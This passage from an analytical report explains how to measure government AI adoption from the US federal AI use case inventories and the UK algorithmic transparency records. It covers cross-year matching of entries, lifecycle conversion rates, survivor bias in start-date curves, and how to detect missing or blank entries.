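The level of concentration is more reliable. The five largest agencies supplied over half of all entries in each of the three releases. Their share was 52% in both 2024 and 2025, even though NASA and the Energy Department had displaced Homeland Security and Interior from the top five by 2025. One large department's decision about what to enter can therefore change the government-wide total more than all the small agencies together, so forecasters should look at growth agency by agency. The median agency's growth rate is also useful alongside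 the total because one outlier barely affects it.

An agency's number of entries depends on how finely its officials divide their AI. Brookings learned from interviews that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R or Stata as use cases, occasionally several times, while others left them out.

### Linking entries across years

An analyst cannot use totals to determine whether last year's pilots went into service, and instead has to find the same use in two releases. Identifiers don't help, because the 2024 file has none and those in the 2023 and 2025 files have different formats. Das and colleagues tried matching by identifier first and found no links.

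Matching entries by name works much better. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Das and colleagues also began with names, after converting titles to lower case and removing punctuation and the term "AI". They compared entries only within the same agency and accepted a match only if it was unique in both directions. Exact titles gave them 1,126 links. Another 18 came from repeated titles that they could tell apart by bureau, such as two Justice Department entries both called "Thomson Reuters CLEAR". A final 18 came from long titles that had gained or lost a few words at the end.

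For the remaining entries they scored every possible pair on a scale from 0 to 1:

**S = 0.72 × title score + 0.20 × description score + 0.08 × bureau score**

The title score is a weighted sum, 0.45R + 0.35J + 0.20C. R measures how much the two titles share the same runs of characters. J is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. C is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter title. The bureau score uses the same formula, and the description score is 0.60J + 0.40C.

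For example, one match pairs a 2024 entry called "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" with a 2025 entry called "Taxpayer 90". The titles share two words out of four, so J is 0.5. Both words of the shorter title appear in the longer one, so C is 1. R is about 0.54, because the 11 characters they share, counted once in each title, make up 22 of the 41 characters in total. The title score is therefore 0.45 × 0.54 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1, or 0.62. Its weight is 0.72, so it contributes about 0.44 to S. The descriptions add nothing and the bureau names add roughly 0.07, which brings S to 0.51.

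An entry can have several plausible partners. Das and colleagues chose among them with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Picking the highest individual score first can produce worse matches. Suppose old entry A scores 0.80 with new entry X and 0.75 with Y, while old entry B scores 0.78 with X and 0.30 with Y. Pairing A with X first leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.10. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.53 and is far more likely to be correct.

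A proposed pair then went to human review if S was at least 0.48 and either the title score was at least 0.50, or the title score was at least 0.35 and the description score was at least 0.45. The first author read 186 such pairs for 2024–2025, accepted 170 and rejected 16.

A reviewer has to check the matches because the scores only rank candidate pairs. The reviewer could not decide whether "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" and "NBS Virtual Assistant", a pair from 2023–2024, were the same system, even though they scored 0.56, higher than the two Taxpayer 90 entries. "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48 but were plainly different systems.

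The matching produced 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025, of which 87% came from the title rules and did not depend on the scores. Links to 2023 are much scarcer, with 254 between 2023 and 2024 and only 150 uses linked across all three releases. Das and colleagues checked those 150 chains against links they had made directly between 2023 and 2025. The two agreed in 143 cases and conflicted in one, and the other six had no direct link. False links therefore seem rare, but the check is weaker evidence about missed links.

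Retired entries give a rough estimate of how many links the method missed. Under OMB's definition, an agency can list a use as retired in 2025 only if it reported that use the year before, so every retired entry should match one from 2024. Das and colleagues matched 258 of the 314 retired entries in the 2025 file, leaving 18% unmatched. Some of those may never have been in the public 2024 file, perhaps because agencies withheld them. But if the method missed 18% of all true links, about 290 more uses continued from 2024 to 2025 than the 1,332 it found.

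Entries in the 2025 release with no link to 2024 may not be new uses of AI. There are 2,279 of them, more than the total number of entries in the 2024 release. At least 407 belong to NASA, which says its use of AI did not change much. Others are older entries that were renamed, or that were split or merged, which one-to-one matching cannot represent.

The 801 unmatched entries from 2024 are just as ambiguous. Agencies were supposed to list discontinued uses as retired, so an entry that disappeared may have moved to the commercial file, fallen outside the rules, changed its name or belonged to an agency that closed.

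### What became of the matched uses

Das and colleagues compared the lifecycle stage of each matched use in the two releases. Rows show the 2024 stage and columns show the 2025 stage.

| 2024 stage | Total | Deployed | Pilot | Pre-deployment | Retired | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 584 | 450 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 33 |
| Pilot | 171 | 51 | 62 | 21 | 29 | 8 |
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 75 | 51 | 269 | 128 | 20 |
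| Retired | 26 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 2 |
| Unknown | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,332 | 579 | 119 | 313 | 258 | 63 |

These figures give conversion rates, the share of projects that go into service within a year. Of 543 uses in pre-deployment, 75 (14%) were deployed a year later, 128 (24%) had been retired, and half were still in pre-deployment. Pilots were deployed more often, with 51 of 171 (30%) going into service and 29 (17%) ending. A forecaster who counts every planned use as future adoption will therefore greatly overestimate it, at least over one year.

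The table also shows that 450 of the 584 deployed uses, or 77%, were still deployed a year later. If the 33 with an unknown stage in 2025 were also still deployed, the rate would be 83%. Even then, roughly one in six would have left service or changed stage within a year, which is a lot of turnover for government software.

Some of this movement is probably relabelling. Sixteen deployed uses went back to pre-deployment and three retired uses came back into use, which can happen but is unusual. The pilot rate is even less certain, because Das and colleagues treated the 2024 stage "implementation and assessment" as equivalent to a pilot. That stage may also cover systems that an agency had already decided to roll out, which would be more likely to reach deployment than real pilots.

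Matching also introduces biases. The table omits deployed uses that disappeared without a "retired" entry, so true survival is probably lower than 77–83%. The conversion estimate may be too low, because projects sometimes change their names when they go live, and a big enough change would prevent a match. 2025 was also an unusual year, with a new administration, heavy staff cuts and the end of USAID, so one pair of releases is not enough to tell whether agencies usually abandon this many projects.

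The number of deployed uses in the matched group fell slightly, from 584 to 579, as 134 uses left the deployed stage and 129 entered it. The group includes only uses that were already in the 2024 release, so it leaves out every new use. The decline therefore doesn't show that federal AI stopped growing.

Growth in deployed AI therefore depends on the unmatched entries. The 2025 release has 1,040 deployed entries, of which 579 match a 2024 entry and 461 do not. If x is the number of unmatched deployed entries in 2024, the change in the total is:

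**(579 − 584) + (461 − x) = 456 − x**

An analyst can count x directly in the 2024 file. If the unmatched 2024 entries were deployed at the same rate as the matched ones (44%), x would be about 351. Deployed entries would then have grown 11%, from 935 to 1,040, far below the headline 69%.

The true figure is probably higher than 11%. Deployed systems are likely to keep their names, which would make them easier to match and x smaller than 351. Some of the 338 entries without a stage are also almost certainly deployed. Still, x would have to be as low as about 31 for deployed entries to have grown as fast as the total.

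### Rebuilding a curve from start dates

The 2025 inventory can produce a time series on its own, because OMB asked that year for the date when each use became operational or its pilot began. An analyst can count how many of the deployed entries had started by the end of 2020, 2021 and so on. Every count follows the same rules, interpreted the same way, so changes in definitions between releases don't affect the trend. Late reporting doesn't affect it either, as long as the agency had reported the use by 2025.

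The weakness of this calculation is survivor bias. The 2025 release lists only the uses that lasted until 2025 and those that ended recently enough for agencies to list them once more as retired. A chatbot that an agency launched in 2021 and shut down in 2023 is probably missing. The curve is therefore too low for past years, especially the earliest ones, which makes growth look faster than it was.

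If a constant share s of uses survives each year, the reconstructed number of uses k years ago is the true number at that time multiplied by sᵏ. For example, if an agency always has 500 AI uses in service and replaces a fifth of them every year, its latest inventory would list only 400 that started more than a year ago, 320 that started more than two years ago and 256 that started more than three years ago. The reconstructed number would rise by 25% a year, even though the true number stayed at 500.

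If real growth is g and the survival rate is s, apparent growth is (1 + g)/s − 1. The survival rates from the matched uses are 77% to 83%, so a flat total would appear to grow by about 20% to 30% a year.

To correct the curve, an analyst divides each past count by sᵏ. The result is very sensitive to s. Suppose that 790 of the 1,040 deployed entries had started before the end of 2024 (an invented number). Uncorrected growth over the following year would be 32%. With 83% survival, the true number at the end of 2024 would have been about 952 and growth would be 9%. With 77% survival, the number would have been about 1,026 and growth would be 1%. The error compounds over several years, and there is no reason to assume that survival stayed the same from 2020 to 2025. The corrected curve is reasonable for the most recent year or two but mostly guesswork before that.

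Retired entries can help with the most recent year, since the analyst can add them back to the counts for dates before they were retired. But the 2025 release has no retirement dates, so the analyst can't tell exactly when to stop counting each entry. For the period up to 2024, the 2024 file is better because it has a separate date for each phase.

Agencies may also read the 2025 question about dates differently. If a system went on trial in 2022 and into service in 2025, one agency may enter 2022 and another 2025. Uses still in pre-deployment have no start date, so the curve cannot include them. Clusters on 1 January or 1 October, the first day of the federal fiscal year, are also worth checking because officials may have entered a rough date.

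Start dates are most useful when combined with the links between releases. Of the 461 deployed entries in 2025 with no match in 2024, some will have start dates before 16 December 2024, when agencies had to submit that year's inventory. Agencies were already running or testing those systems, so they are not new AI. Either the link to a 2024 entry was missed, the 2024 rules excluded the use, or the agency failed to report it. Entries with later dates are much better candidates for real growth. An analyst can estimate growth by counting those later entries and subtracting the deployed uses that ended during the year. This estimate does not depend on how completely agencies reported in 2024.

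## Finding what US agencies left out or left blank

Start dates and matched uses can only measure growth in what agencies entered. An agency may publish no inventory, leave a use out of its inventory, enter something wrongly, or leave fields blank, and each problem needs its own check.

| Gap | How to detect it | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inventory | Compare the agencies that published with agencies whose AI use other sources document | Too few agencies and entries, then false growth once the agency publishes |
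| Missing entry | Search the agency's privacy documents, fact sheets and contracts for systems it did not list | Too few entries, then false growth if the agency adds them |
| Wrong entry | Look for duplicates, later withdrawals, and dates that contradict the lifecycle stage | Usually too many entries |
| Blank field | Work out which entries had to answer, then count blanks by agency | Correct total, but misleading shares and trends |

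### Missing inventories

Agencies were due to post their first inventories by March 2022. Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for them that October and November for *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). The order did not say whether agencies without AI had to publish anything, so a missing inventory could mean that an agency had ignored the order or that it had no AI. The researchers therefore narrowed their search in steps. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76% had no uses in any published inventory, either their own or their parent department's. The share was 62% among the 125 with more than 400 employees, and still 47% among the 49 identified as using AI in the 2019 census.

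The 47% figure is the best measure of non-compliance because few of those agencies could have had nothing to report. Some may have stopped using AI after 2019, but others must have started. The census also counted only machine learning.

Even an agency's statement that it has no AI needs checking. GAO (2023) reviewed 23 large civilian agencies, and three of them, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration, said they had no uses. The 2019 census had found AI at the housing department. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the National Science Foundation posted an inventory stating that it had no uses that met the order's requirements. But GAO found that the foundation had submitted six uses to OMB and cleared none for release. An agency that publishes an inventory with no uses may therefore have AI but consider none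 of it publishable.

GAO reported in May 2026 that the Small Business Administration had also used AI, adopting a machine-learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Officials missed the model because they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office. In 2024 they compiled an internal list of 21 uses at various stages and promised on the agency's website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. They could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left. The agency paused all its AI in March 2025 and published its first inventory, with seven uses, a year later.

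This agency went from 21 AI uses, some of which it never deployed, to a general pause and a few early experiments. Its AI use probably declined, but the public register shows it growing from no uses to seven.

The 47% figure is out of date. The number of agencies with entries rose from 21 in the 2023 release to 41 in the 2025 release, and OMB now requires agencies without AI to say so. But some of the growth in entries between those releases came from agencies that were reporting for the first time and may already have been using AI.

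### Missing entries

Missing entries are harder to find because nobody has a complete list to compare with the inventory. Lawrence and colleagues searched other public documents for systems that agencies had not listed. Customs and Border Protection, for example, uses facial recognition to check travellers as they enter and leave the country. It had published six privacy impact assessments and a website about the system, but the Homeland Security inventory left it out while listing other uses by the agency.

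Lawrence and colleagues also looked at which parts of a department had reported. The Energy Department's published inventory had 45 uses from only three offices, 34 of them from Idaho National Laboratory. Its fossil energy office was not among the three, although it had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those projects may have been research, which agencies were supposed to leave out. But each of the three offices listed a single contact for all its uses, which led Lawrence and colleagues to suspect that offices without a designated person had not replied. An analyst can run the same check on any release by counting entries per bureau and looking more closely at any bureau that has none when similar bureaus have dozens.

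Entries are also missing from the public record because agencies don't publish every use they submit to OMB. For fiscal 2022, GAO counted 888 of the 1,241 submitted uses as public and 353 as undisclosed. But it counted a use as undisclosed whenever an agency had not answered the question about release, so agencies had not necessarily decided to withhold all 353. GAO counted none of the Energy Department's 117 uses as public, even though Lawrence and colleagues had found 45 on the department's website.

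Missing entries are still turning up. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

Bracken also reports that the agency signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January 2026 for a fraud prevention pilot. If this is the same pilot, it may have started too late for the 2025 inventory and may be missing only because inventories are annual. The inspector general made six recommendations, including a process for collecting AI uses from the whole agency. The agency agreed to all six but had not yet provided evidence that it had carried them out.

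Brookings notes that the inventories do not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration launched in early 2025 to cut waste and fraud. It does not say why agencies left this AI out, and there is no estimate of how much there was. One guess is that DOGE staff brought in tools without telling the offices that compile the inventories. The omission makes the 2025 count too low by an unknown amount, and analysts should say so instead of inventing a correction.

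These checks can prove that an inventory is incomplete, but not how incomplete it is. None of these audits estimated the share of AI systems that agencies reported, which would require sampling real systems from another source and counting how many appear in the inventory.

### Wrong entries

Agencies also list things they should not. GAO compared the fiscal 2022 submissions with the official instructions and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. Homeland Security and the State Department had included uses they later decided were not AI. State withdrew 15 of its 71 entries, about a fifth, for this reason. Four agencies had duplicates, including eight entries with matching names and summaries. Agencies had also wrongly included 277 research uses, which far outnumbered these other errors.

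Five agencies passed: the Justice and Education Departments, the Social Security Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Personnel Management. Together they had listed only 19 uses, or 1.5% of the total. GAO checked whether agencies had given full information about the uses they reported, not whether they had reported every use, so passing is little evidence that an agency's list was complete. The Justice Department passed with four entries, and two years later it listed 240.

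An entry can also describe a real project inaccurately. The Small Business Administration listed 2025 operational dates for all seven of its AI uses, but officials told GAO that the projects were at an early stage and did not yet involve end users. Counting launches by start date alone would include all seven. It is safer to require both a start date and a deployed stage, and to read the description when the two seem inconsistent.

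GAO recommended that each of the 15 agencies correct its inventory. Its recommendations page still lists all 15 recommendations as open. But the notes on that page date from 2024, before agencies submitted that year's inventories, so they are not evidence about the 2025 data. The notes do show that the first corrections were slow. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs each provided a 2023 inventory, and GAO found that both still had gaps.

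Some of the data has since improved. In the fiscal 2022 submissions, 346 uses had no lifecycle stage and 151 had one that was not among the permitted options, together 40% of all uses. In the 2025 release, about 9% had no usable stage. Recent counts of deployed uses are therefore much more reliable than early ones.

### Blank fields

A blank is a reporting failure only if the agency had to answer, so Das and colleagues compared only uses for which OMB required an answer in both 2024 and 2025. They separated true blanks from answers such as "no", "not applicable", "to be determined" and "withheld".

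Most of the changes came from two agencies. The Justice Department filled in fields it had left blank in 2024, while Veterans Affairs stopped filling in fields it had previously completed.

| Question | Uses compared | Gained an answer | Of which Justice | Lost an answer | Of which Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Use of personal information | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
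| Security authorisation | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

In 2024, the Veterans Affairs entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score listed the patient data behind the score, including laboratory results and social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status as inputs. In 2025 the department left those questions blank. Das and colleagues found no indication that the system itself had changed.

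Reporting habits like these can create false trends. The Justice Department left the question about personal information blank on every entry that had to answer it in 2024, and on none in 2025. Among all entries that had to answer, the share that reported using personal information rose from 14.5% to 22.8% between those years, which could be mistaken for AI spreading into more sensitive work.

Suppose two agencies each list 100 AI uses, and 40 of each agency's uses involve personal information. If only one agency answers the question about personal information in the first year, the file shows 40 such uses out of 200, or 20%. If both answer in the second year, it shows 40%, although nothing has changed. Excluding blank answers would give 40% in both years, but this doesn't work if the agencies differ. If the agency that answers late has 60 such uses and the other has 20, the share among completed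 answers still rises from 20% to 40%.

An analyst could instead keep only the 289 uses with an answer in both years. That makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the Justice Department, which gave no answers in 2024, and Veterans Affairs, which gave none in 2025.

The other option is to calculate the range of possible values by treating every blank first as "no" and then as "yes". Of the 485 uses in the comparison, 105 had a blank answer in 2024 and 93 did in 2025, so the ranges are about 22 and 19 percentage points wide. Both are wider than the apparent 8-point increase in the full inventory, so the inventory cannot show whether federal AI is using more personal information.

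Answers about security authorisation, the approval that a federal information system needs before it can operate, are just as hard to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025, 199 uses gained or lost an answer, for a net gain of only 21. The Interior Department went from answering "yes" 75.4% of the time in 2024 to answering "no" 88.4% of the time in 2025. It may have changed its process or read the question differently. An authorisation can also cover a larger system that contains the AI, so a "yes" does not establish that anyone reviewed the AI itself.

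Agencies can leave fewer answers blank without giving more information. They left 34.5% of required answers about demographic variables blank, down from 57.6%, but the number of entries that named any such variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Many of the new answers were general assurances that the agency was following the law.

The questions about risk have the most serious gaps. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk. A use counts as incomplete if even one of the form's nine questions for these uses is unanswered, so the share of missing answers could be much lower. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being missing, 87% of uses would lack at least one. In practice, the blanks cluster by agency. Das and colleagues found that 102 deployed high-impact entries, or 45%, had no answer about potential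 impacts, and 94 of those came from Veterans Affairs.

Some of these gaps have since closed. After a deadline in April 2026, Veterans Affairs completed its risk answers for most of its uses and moved the others into categories that do not require them. OMB's combined file predates these changes, so it makes the department's current reporting look worse than it is. Moving a use to another category removes a blank without adding information, so an analyst should count recategorized uses separately from completed answers.

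Sometimes OMB does not ask for the information. In 2024, it did not ask agencies which AI technique each use relied on, so GAO asked 11 agencies to confirm which of their uses were generative for its report *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so GAO classified its entries itself. The count of generative uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses at these agencies rose from 571 to 1,110. Better overall reporting would have raised both counts, so the rise in the generative share from 6% to 25% is stronger evidence of a real shift toward generative AI than the ninefold increase in generative uses.

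Even the rise in generative AI's share of uses may be overstated. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because the guidance had clarified the definition of research. If the uses removed were mostly older kinds of AI, removing them would raise the generative share. NASA reported some generative uses in 2023 and none in 2024, but it is hard to believe that its staff had stopped using generative AI. Of the 282 generative uses, 159 were still being planned or developed. GAO considered the data reliable enough for a general overview, and forecasts should not rely on it for more than that.

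### Is the inventory close to a census?

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, uses the 2025 inventory to illustrate a typology of how organisations use AI. He calls the inventory "close to a census of its population rather than a selection", because federal agencies must report whatever AI they use.

The inventory is closer to a census than his private-sector source, a set of cases that the World Economic Forum selected for their proven results. But he treats a duty to report as if it guaranteed a complete report. The duty has exceptions, including national security systems and most basic research, and agencies can put everyday commercial AI in a separate file. Compliance has also been poor. Nearly half of the agencies known to use AI were missing in 2022, and the Small Business Administration published nothing until 2026.

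Castellacci could place only 1,140 of the 3,611 entries, or 32%, on three of his typology's dimensions. He left some entries uncoded because labels such as "natural language processing" did not fit a single category. Only 44% of entries state whether the agency bought the AI or built it, but agencies did not have to answer that question for many entries, and where they did, they left fewer than 3% blank. These figures do not prove that agencies left out AI systems.

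The low coverage limits what he can conclude from the entries he coded. He reports that 72% of them aim at efficiency, but they are a non-random third of the inventory. Agencies did not have to answer the sourcing question for uses in pre-deployment, so those uses are probably under-represented. The inventory works well as a source of real examples for his typology, since finding examples does not require complete data. To estimate how common each type is, he would need complete data or at least a known rate of omission, which nobody has measured.

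## Using the UK's algorithmic transparency records

The US inventory has a yearly deadline, but UK public bodies publish a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) whenever they finish writing and clearing it, which may be years after they started using the tool it describes. The number of records has grown about twentyfold since spring 2024, but very little of that growth is evidence that the government is using more AI.

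The government launched the standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme and made it mandatory for central government on 6 February 2024. It did not publish its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* until 17 December that year. For ten months, departments had to publish records but had no final rules on which tools needed one.

### Which tools need a record

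Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 briefly explains to the public what the tool does and why the body uses it. Tier 2 names the team and senior official responsible, any supplier and the type of procurement, and describes the models, data, human review, risks and impact assessments. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) lists every field, including one for the frequency and scale of the tool's use. Answers in that field could give some evidence of how heavily the tool is used, which is rare in a public register.

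Whether a tool needs a record depends on its role in decisions about the public or its direct contact with them, not on how sophisticated it is. Pi and colleagues found that about 10% of registered tools are rule-based classification systems. The repository also has records for the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer and a tool that automatically issues energy bill rebates.

Whether software needs a record depends on how a department uses it. A language model needs one if it summarises the public's responses to a consultation, but not if it summarises a staff meeting. Text recognition needs one when used on application forms, but not on archives. A department could therefore double its use of AI without adding a record, or add a record for a formula it has used for years.

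Public bodies may also publish records that the rules don't require. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology registered an internal chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources, although the scope policy gives internal chatbots as an example of what to leave out. A count of internal chatbots in the repository therefore mostly reflects which teams choose to publish records of them.

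The first phase of the duty covered 16 ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs, and the second covers the remaining departments and the arm's-length bodies that serve or deal with the public. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act are exempt. The duty does not cover local councils in England, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own policies, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. Some councils, police forces and Welsh bodies publish records voluntarily.

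Officials decide what to withhold by imagining a freedom of information request for the full record and publishing whatever they would release in reply. If one field is too sensitive, they shorten it or mark it exempt and publish the rest. They may leave out the whole record only if they could not confirm to the requester that the tool exists. They cannot withhold information because of the cost of answering, and the policy warns against applying commercial confidentiality too broadly.

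These exemptions should have little effect on a count, because a record with half its fields blank can still be counted. But the policy does not require departments to report how many records they withhold entirely, so nobody outside government can check whether this is as rare as the government expects.

### From draft to publication

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023), its guidance for public bodies, describes how departments publish records. A named contact in each department identifies the tools the standard covers. Someone then takes charge of each record, agrees a timetable with contributors, and collects information from the technical team, the staff who use the tool and any supplier. The draft may need clearance from lawyers, data ethics staff, the communications team and senior managers. The department then sends it to the ATRS team, which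 uploads it.

Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. At five hours each, the 59 records online in May 2025 would have taken one person about eight weeks to write. Finding the tools, getting answers from suppliers and getting clearance must take far longer, because writing time cannot explain why so few records existed more than a year after the mandate.

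The scope policy and the guidance also differ on when teams should publish a record. The scope policy requires one once a tool reaches its beta, pilot or production phase, and lets teams submit records for tools at earlier phases. One passage of the guidance also calls for publication when a body pilots or deploys a tool, but another limits publication to tools in production. Yet the repository has a category for tools in pre-deployment. Counts of early-stage tools will therefore depend on which instruction each team followed.

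### A publication curve

The repository gives a publication date for each record, so an analyst can plot exactly how the number of records grew. Totals quoted at the time show the rough shape of that growth. The Government Digital Service reported 59 records in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) and said it had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, which leaves six from before then. Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025) gives a figure from a month earlier. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, and Das and Guha's international comparison give totals for 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a vendor's undated collection of every record, has the highest total.

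| Date | Records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 | Government Digital Service, by subtraction |
| 7 April 2025 | 55 | Think Digital Partners |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| 2026 | 133 | Das and Guha |
| Undated | 136 | Tesseract Academy |

The repository keeps changing, so any quoted total needs a date. Even official figures can be hard to date. The Government Digital Service's roadmap lists "over 70" records under May 2025, but its blog gave the total as 59 on 8 May.

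The number of new records per month rose slightly, from about 4.4 in the first year to 6.0 in the next eleven months. This is a fairly steady flow, as one would expect if officials were working through a queue. In percentage terms, the same series looks like a technology that took off and then slowed, with growth of 883% in the first period and 112% in the second.

Within each year, the records are published in batches. The UK government published one batch on 17 December 2024, the same day as the scope policy. It published another ten records on 28 January 2025, according to PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025). These publication dates don't show when public bodies adopted the tools.

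The Government Digital Service promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept this promise, which did not cover arm's-length bodies. Many of the records published in 2025 must therefore describe a backlog of tools that departments already had before that spring.

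Publishing a backlog of records can greatly distort growth figures. For example, a hypothetical department has 11 in-scope tools at the end of 2024 and 12 at the end of 2025. It has published only two records by the end of 2024 but all 12 by the end of 2025, so its records grow by 500% while its tools grow by 9%. In 2026 it adds another tool and publishes the record promptly, so growth in records falls to 8%. A forecaster who looked only at the records would wrongly conclude that the department's adoption of AI had surged in 2025 and then slowed sharply, when it had added one tool each year.

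The deadline still produced the best available baseline for the UK. By the end of 2025, the repository should have held nearly every relevant tool that departments knew they had in March, which is much better than the six records of 2024. The roadmap overstates the result by calling it "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services, because departments may not have found all their tools and the arm's-length bodies run many of those services.

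### Getting better data from the records

Measuring adoption requires the date a body started using a tool, but none of the fields that Pi and colleagues list contains it. An analyst has to look for that date in the free text, then in contracts and press coverage. The record's publication date is the wrong one to use because it can be much later. Health officials used QCovid, a model that estimates a person's risk from COVID-19, to add patients to the shielding list in February 2021, nine months before the standard existed. QCovid's record appeared in 2022.

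Some tools will have no known start date. If the record lists the tool as in production, the tool started no later than the record's publication date, so the analyst can still calculate a range. Suppose the repository has 100 tools in live use, all with records published after 2023. Forty started before 2024, 20 started later and 40 have no known start date. The government was then using between 40 and 80 of these tools at the end of 2023, and growth since then was between 25% and 150%. The width of that range shows how much the missing dates matter, and each date found would narrow it.

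This calculation has the survivor bias described earlier for the US start dates. The scope policy tells teams to change a retired tool's phase to "Retired", which should keep it in the repository, but only if it already had a record. A department that dropped a tool in 2023, before the mandate, probably never published a record for it.

The phase field roughly separates trials from working tools. It has six options: pre-deployment, beta/pilot, private beta, public beta, production and retired. The three beta options can be grouped as pilots, but any count of AI in use should exclude pre-deployment records.

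Teams don't always keep the phase up to date. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record in 2022 for DARAT, a tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse, while the tool was in pre-deployment. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that nobody had updated the record by 2025, and they learned from another source that the project was on hold. The standard requires updates after a substantive change, but each body decides what counts as substantive and has no fixed deadline. For important tools, the phase is worth checking against news reports or with the contact listed on the record.

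Counting by department is difficult. The repository's search filter lists 37 organisations, whereas Tesseract Academy found 73 distinct public bodies. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Met Office have records but are not in the filter, presumably because their records are filed under a parent department. An analyst can count either parent departments or individual bodies but has to use the same method throughout.

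Of the 37 organisations in the filter, 15 are councils and other local bodies, police forces or Welsh bodies, which publish voluntarily and should be counted separately. They supplied ten of the 36 records that the Government Digital Service described as published in the few months before May 2025, so they can noticeably affect the total.

The filter also includes every department from the first phase except the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, or 16 of 17. The number of departments with at least one record can therefore hardly grow any further. Following those 17 over time is more useful, because bodies that join in the second phase then cannot raise the figure.

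Even rankings of departments are unstable. Pi and colleagues list Education, Science, Health, Business and Justice as the departments with the most records. The Department for Work and Pensions is not on that list, but it is in the top two in Tesseract Academy's collection. The two counts may assign agencies to departments differently, but the simplest explanation is that the department published many records between the two counts.

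Changes to the form can also create a false trend. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service introduced version 4 of the template, adapted for pre-trained models, such as large language models, and for bought products. If language models make up a larger share of later records, it may be partly because their owners found the new form easier to complete. The repository gives each record's template version, so an analyst can at least compare records written on the same form.

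### Comparing the records with surveys

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) is the best outside check on the early records. The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed the main departments and most arm's-length bodies with annual operating spending above about £83 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Legal risks are keeping Government bodies from embracing AI, survey shows*. Of the 87 bodies that replied, 37% had deployed AI, in 74 use cases altogether.

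The answers date from autumn 2023 (Horton, 2024, *AI not widely used in government*), when the register had only a handful of records, not all of them from central government. Many of the 74 uses were probably internal and would not need a record even now. But even if only a quarter were in scope, that would be about 18 tools, three times the six records that existed in May 2024.

The survey shows that government bodies had far more deployed AI than records in 2023. This makes it hard to accept Pi and colleagues' suggestion that the register was small in 2022 partly because fewer algorithmic systems were in use, though there may well have been fewer. The 53 records added by May 2025 are fewer than the 74 uses that bodies had already deployed in 2023, so all the growth in that period could have come from tools already in use in 2023.

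The same survey also gives some reason to expect real growth. About 70% of the bodies, or roughly 61, were piloting or planning AI, with a median of four uses each. If the median refers to those 61 bodies, they were exploring at least 150 uses. Some of these will have gone into service since and may account for some of the newer records. The start dates would help show how many.

A newer survey, reported in Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, found that all departments use AI and 63% have a formal AI strategy, up from 35% in 2025. The 100% figure for AI use isn't comparable with the auditors' 37% from 2023. The auditors surveyed a much larger group, including arm's-length bodies, and counted deployed use cases, while the newer survey may count a department as using AI because its staff have a chatbot.

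If the newer survey is right, the culture department uses AI, yet it isn't listed in the repository's filter. The rules may allow this, but it means that a lack of records is not evidence that a department doesn't use AI.

When a member of Parliament asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government, the minister Ian Murray replied that no single mandatory mechanism counts every operational tool (Murray 2026, *Government Departments*). Eleven days earlier, asked whether his department kept a register of AI systems across government, he had pointed to the transparency records. Both replies are correct, but the records don't provide a reliable total. Tesseract Academy describes reading them all together as "how you see where government AI actually is", which is less accurate than Murray's later reply.

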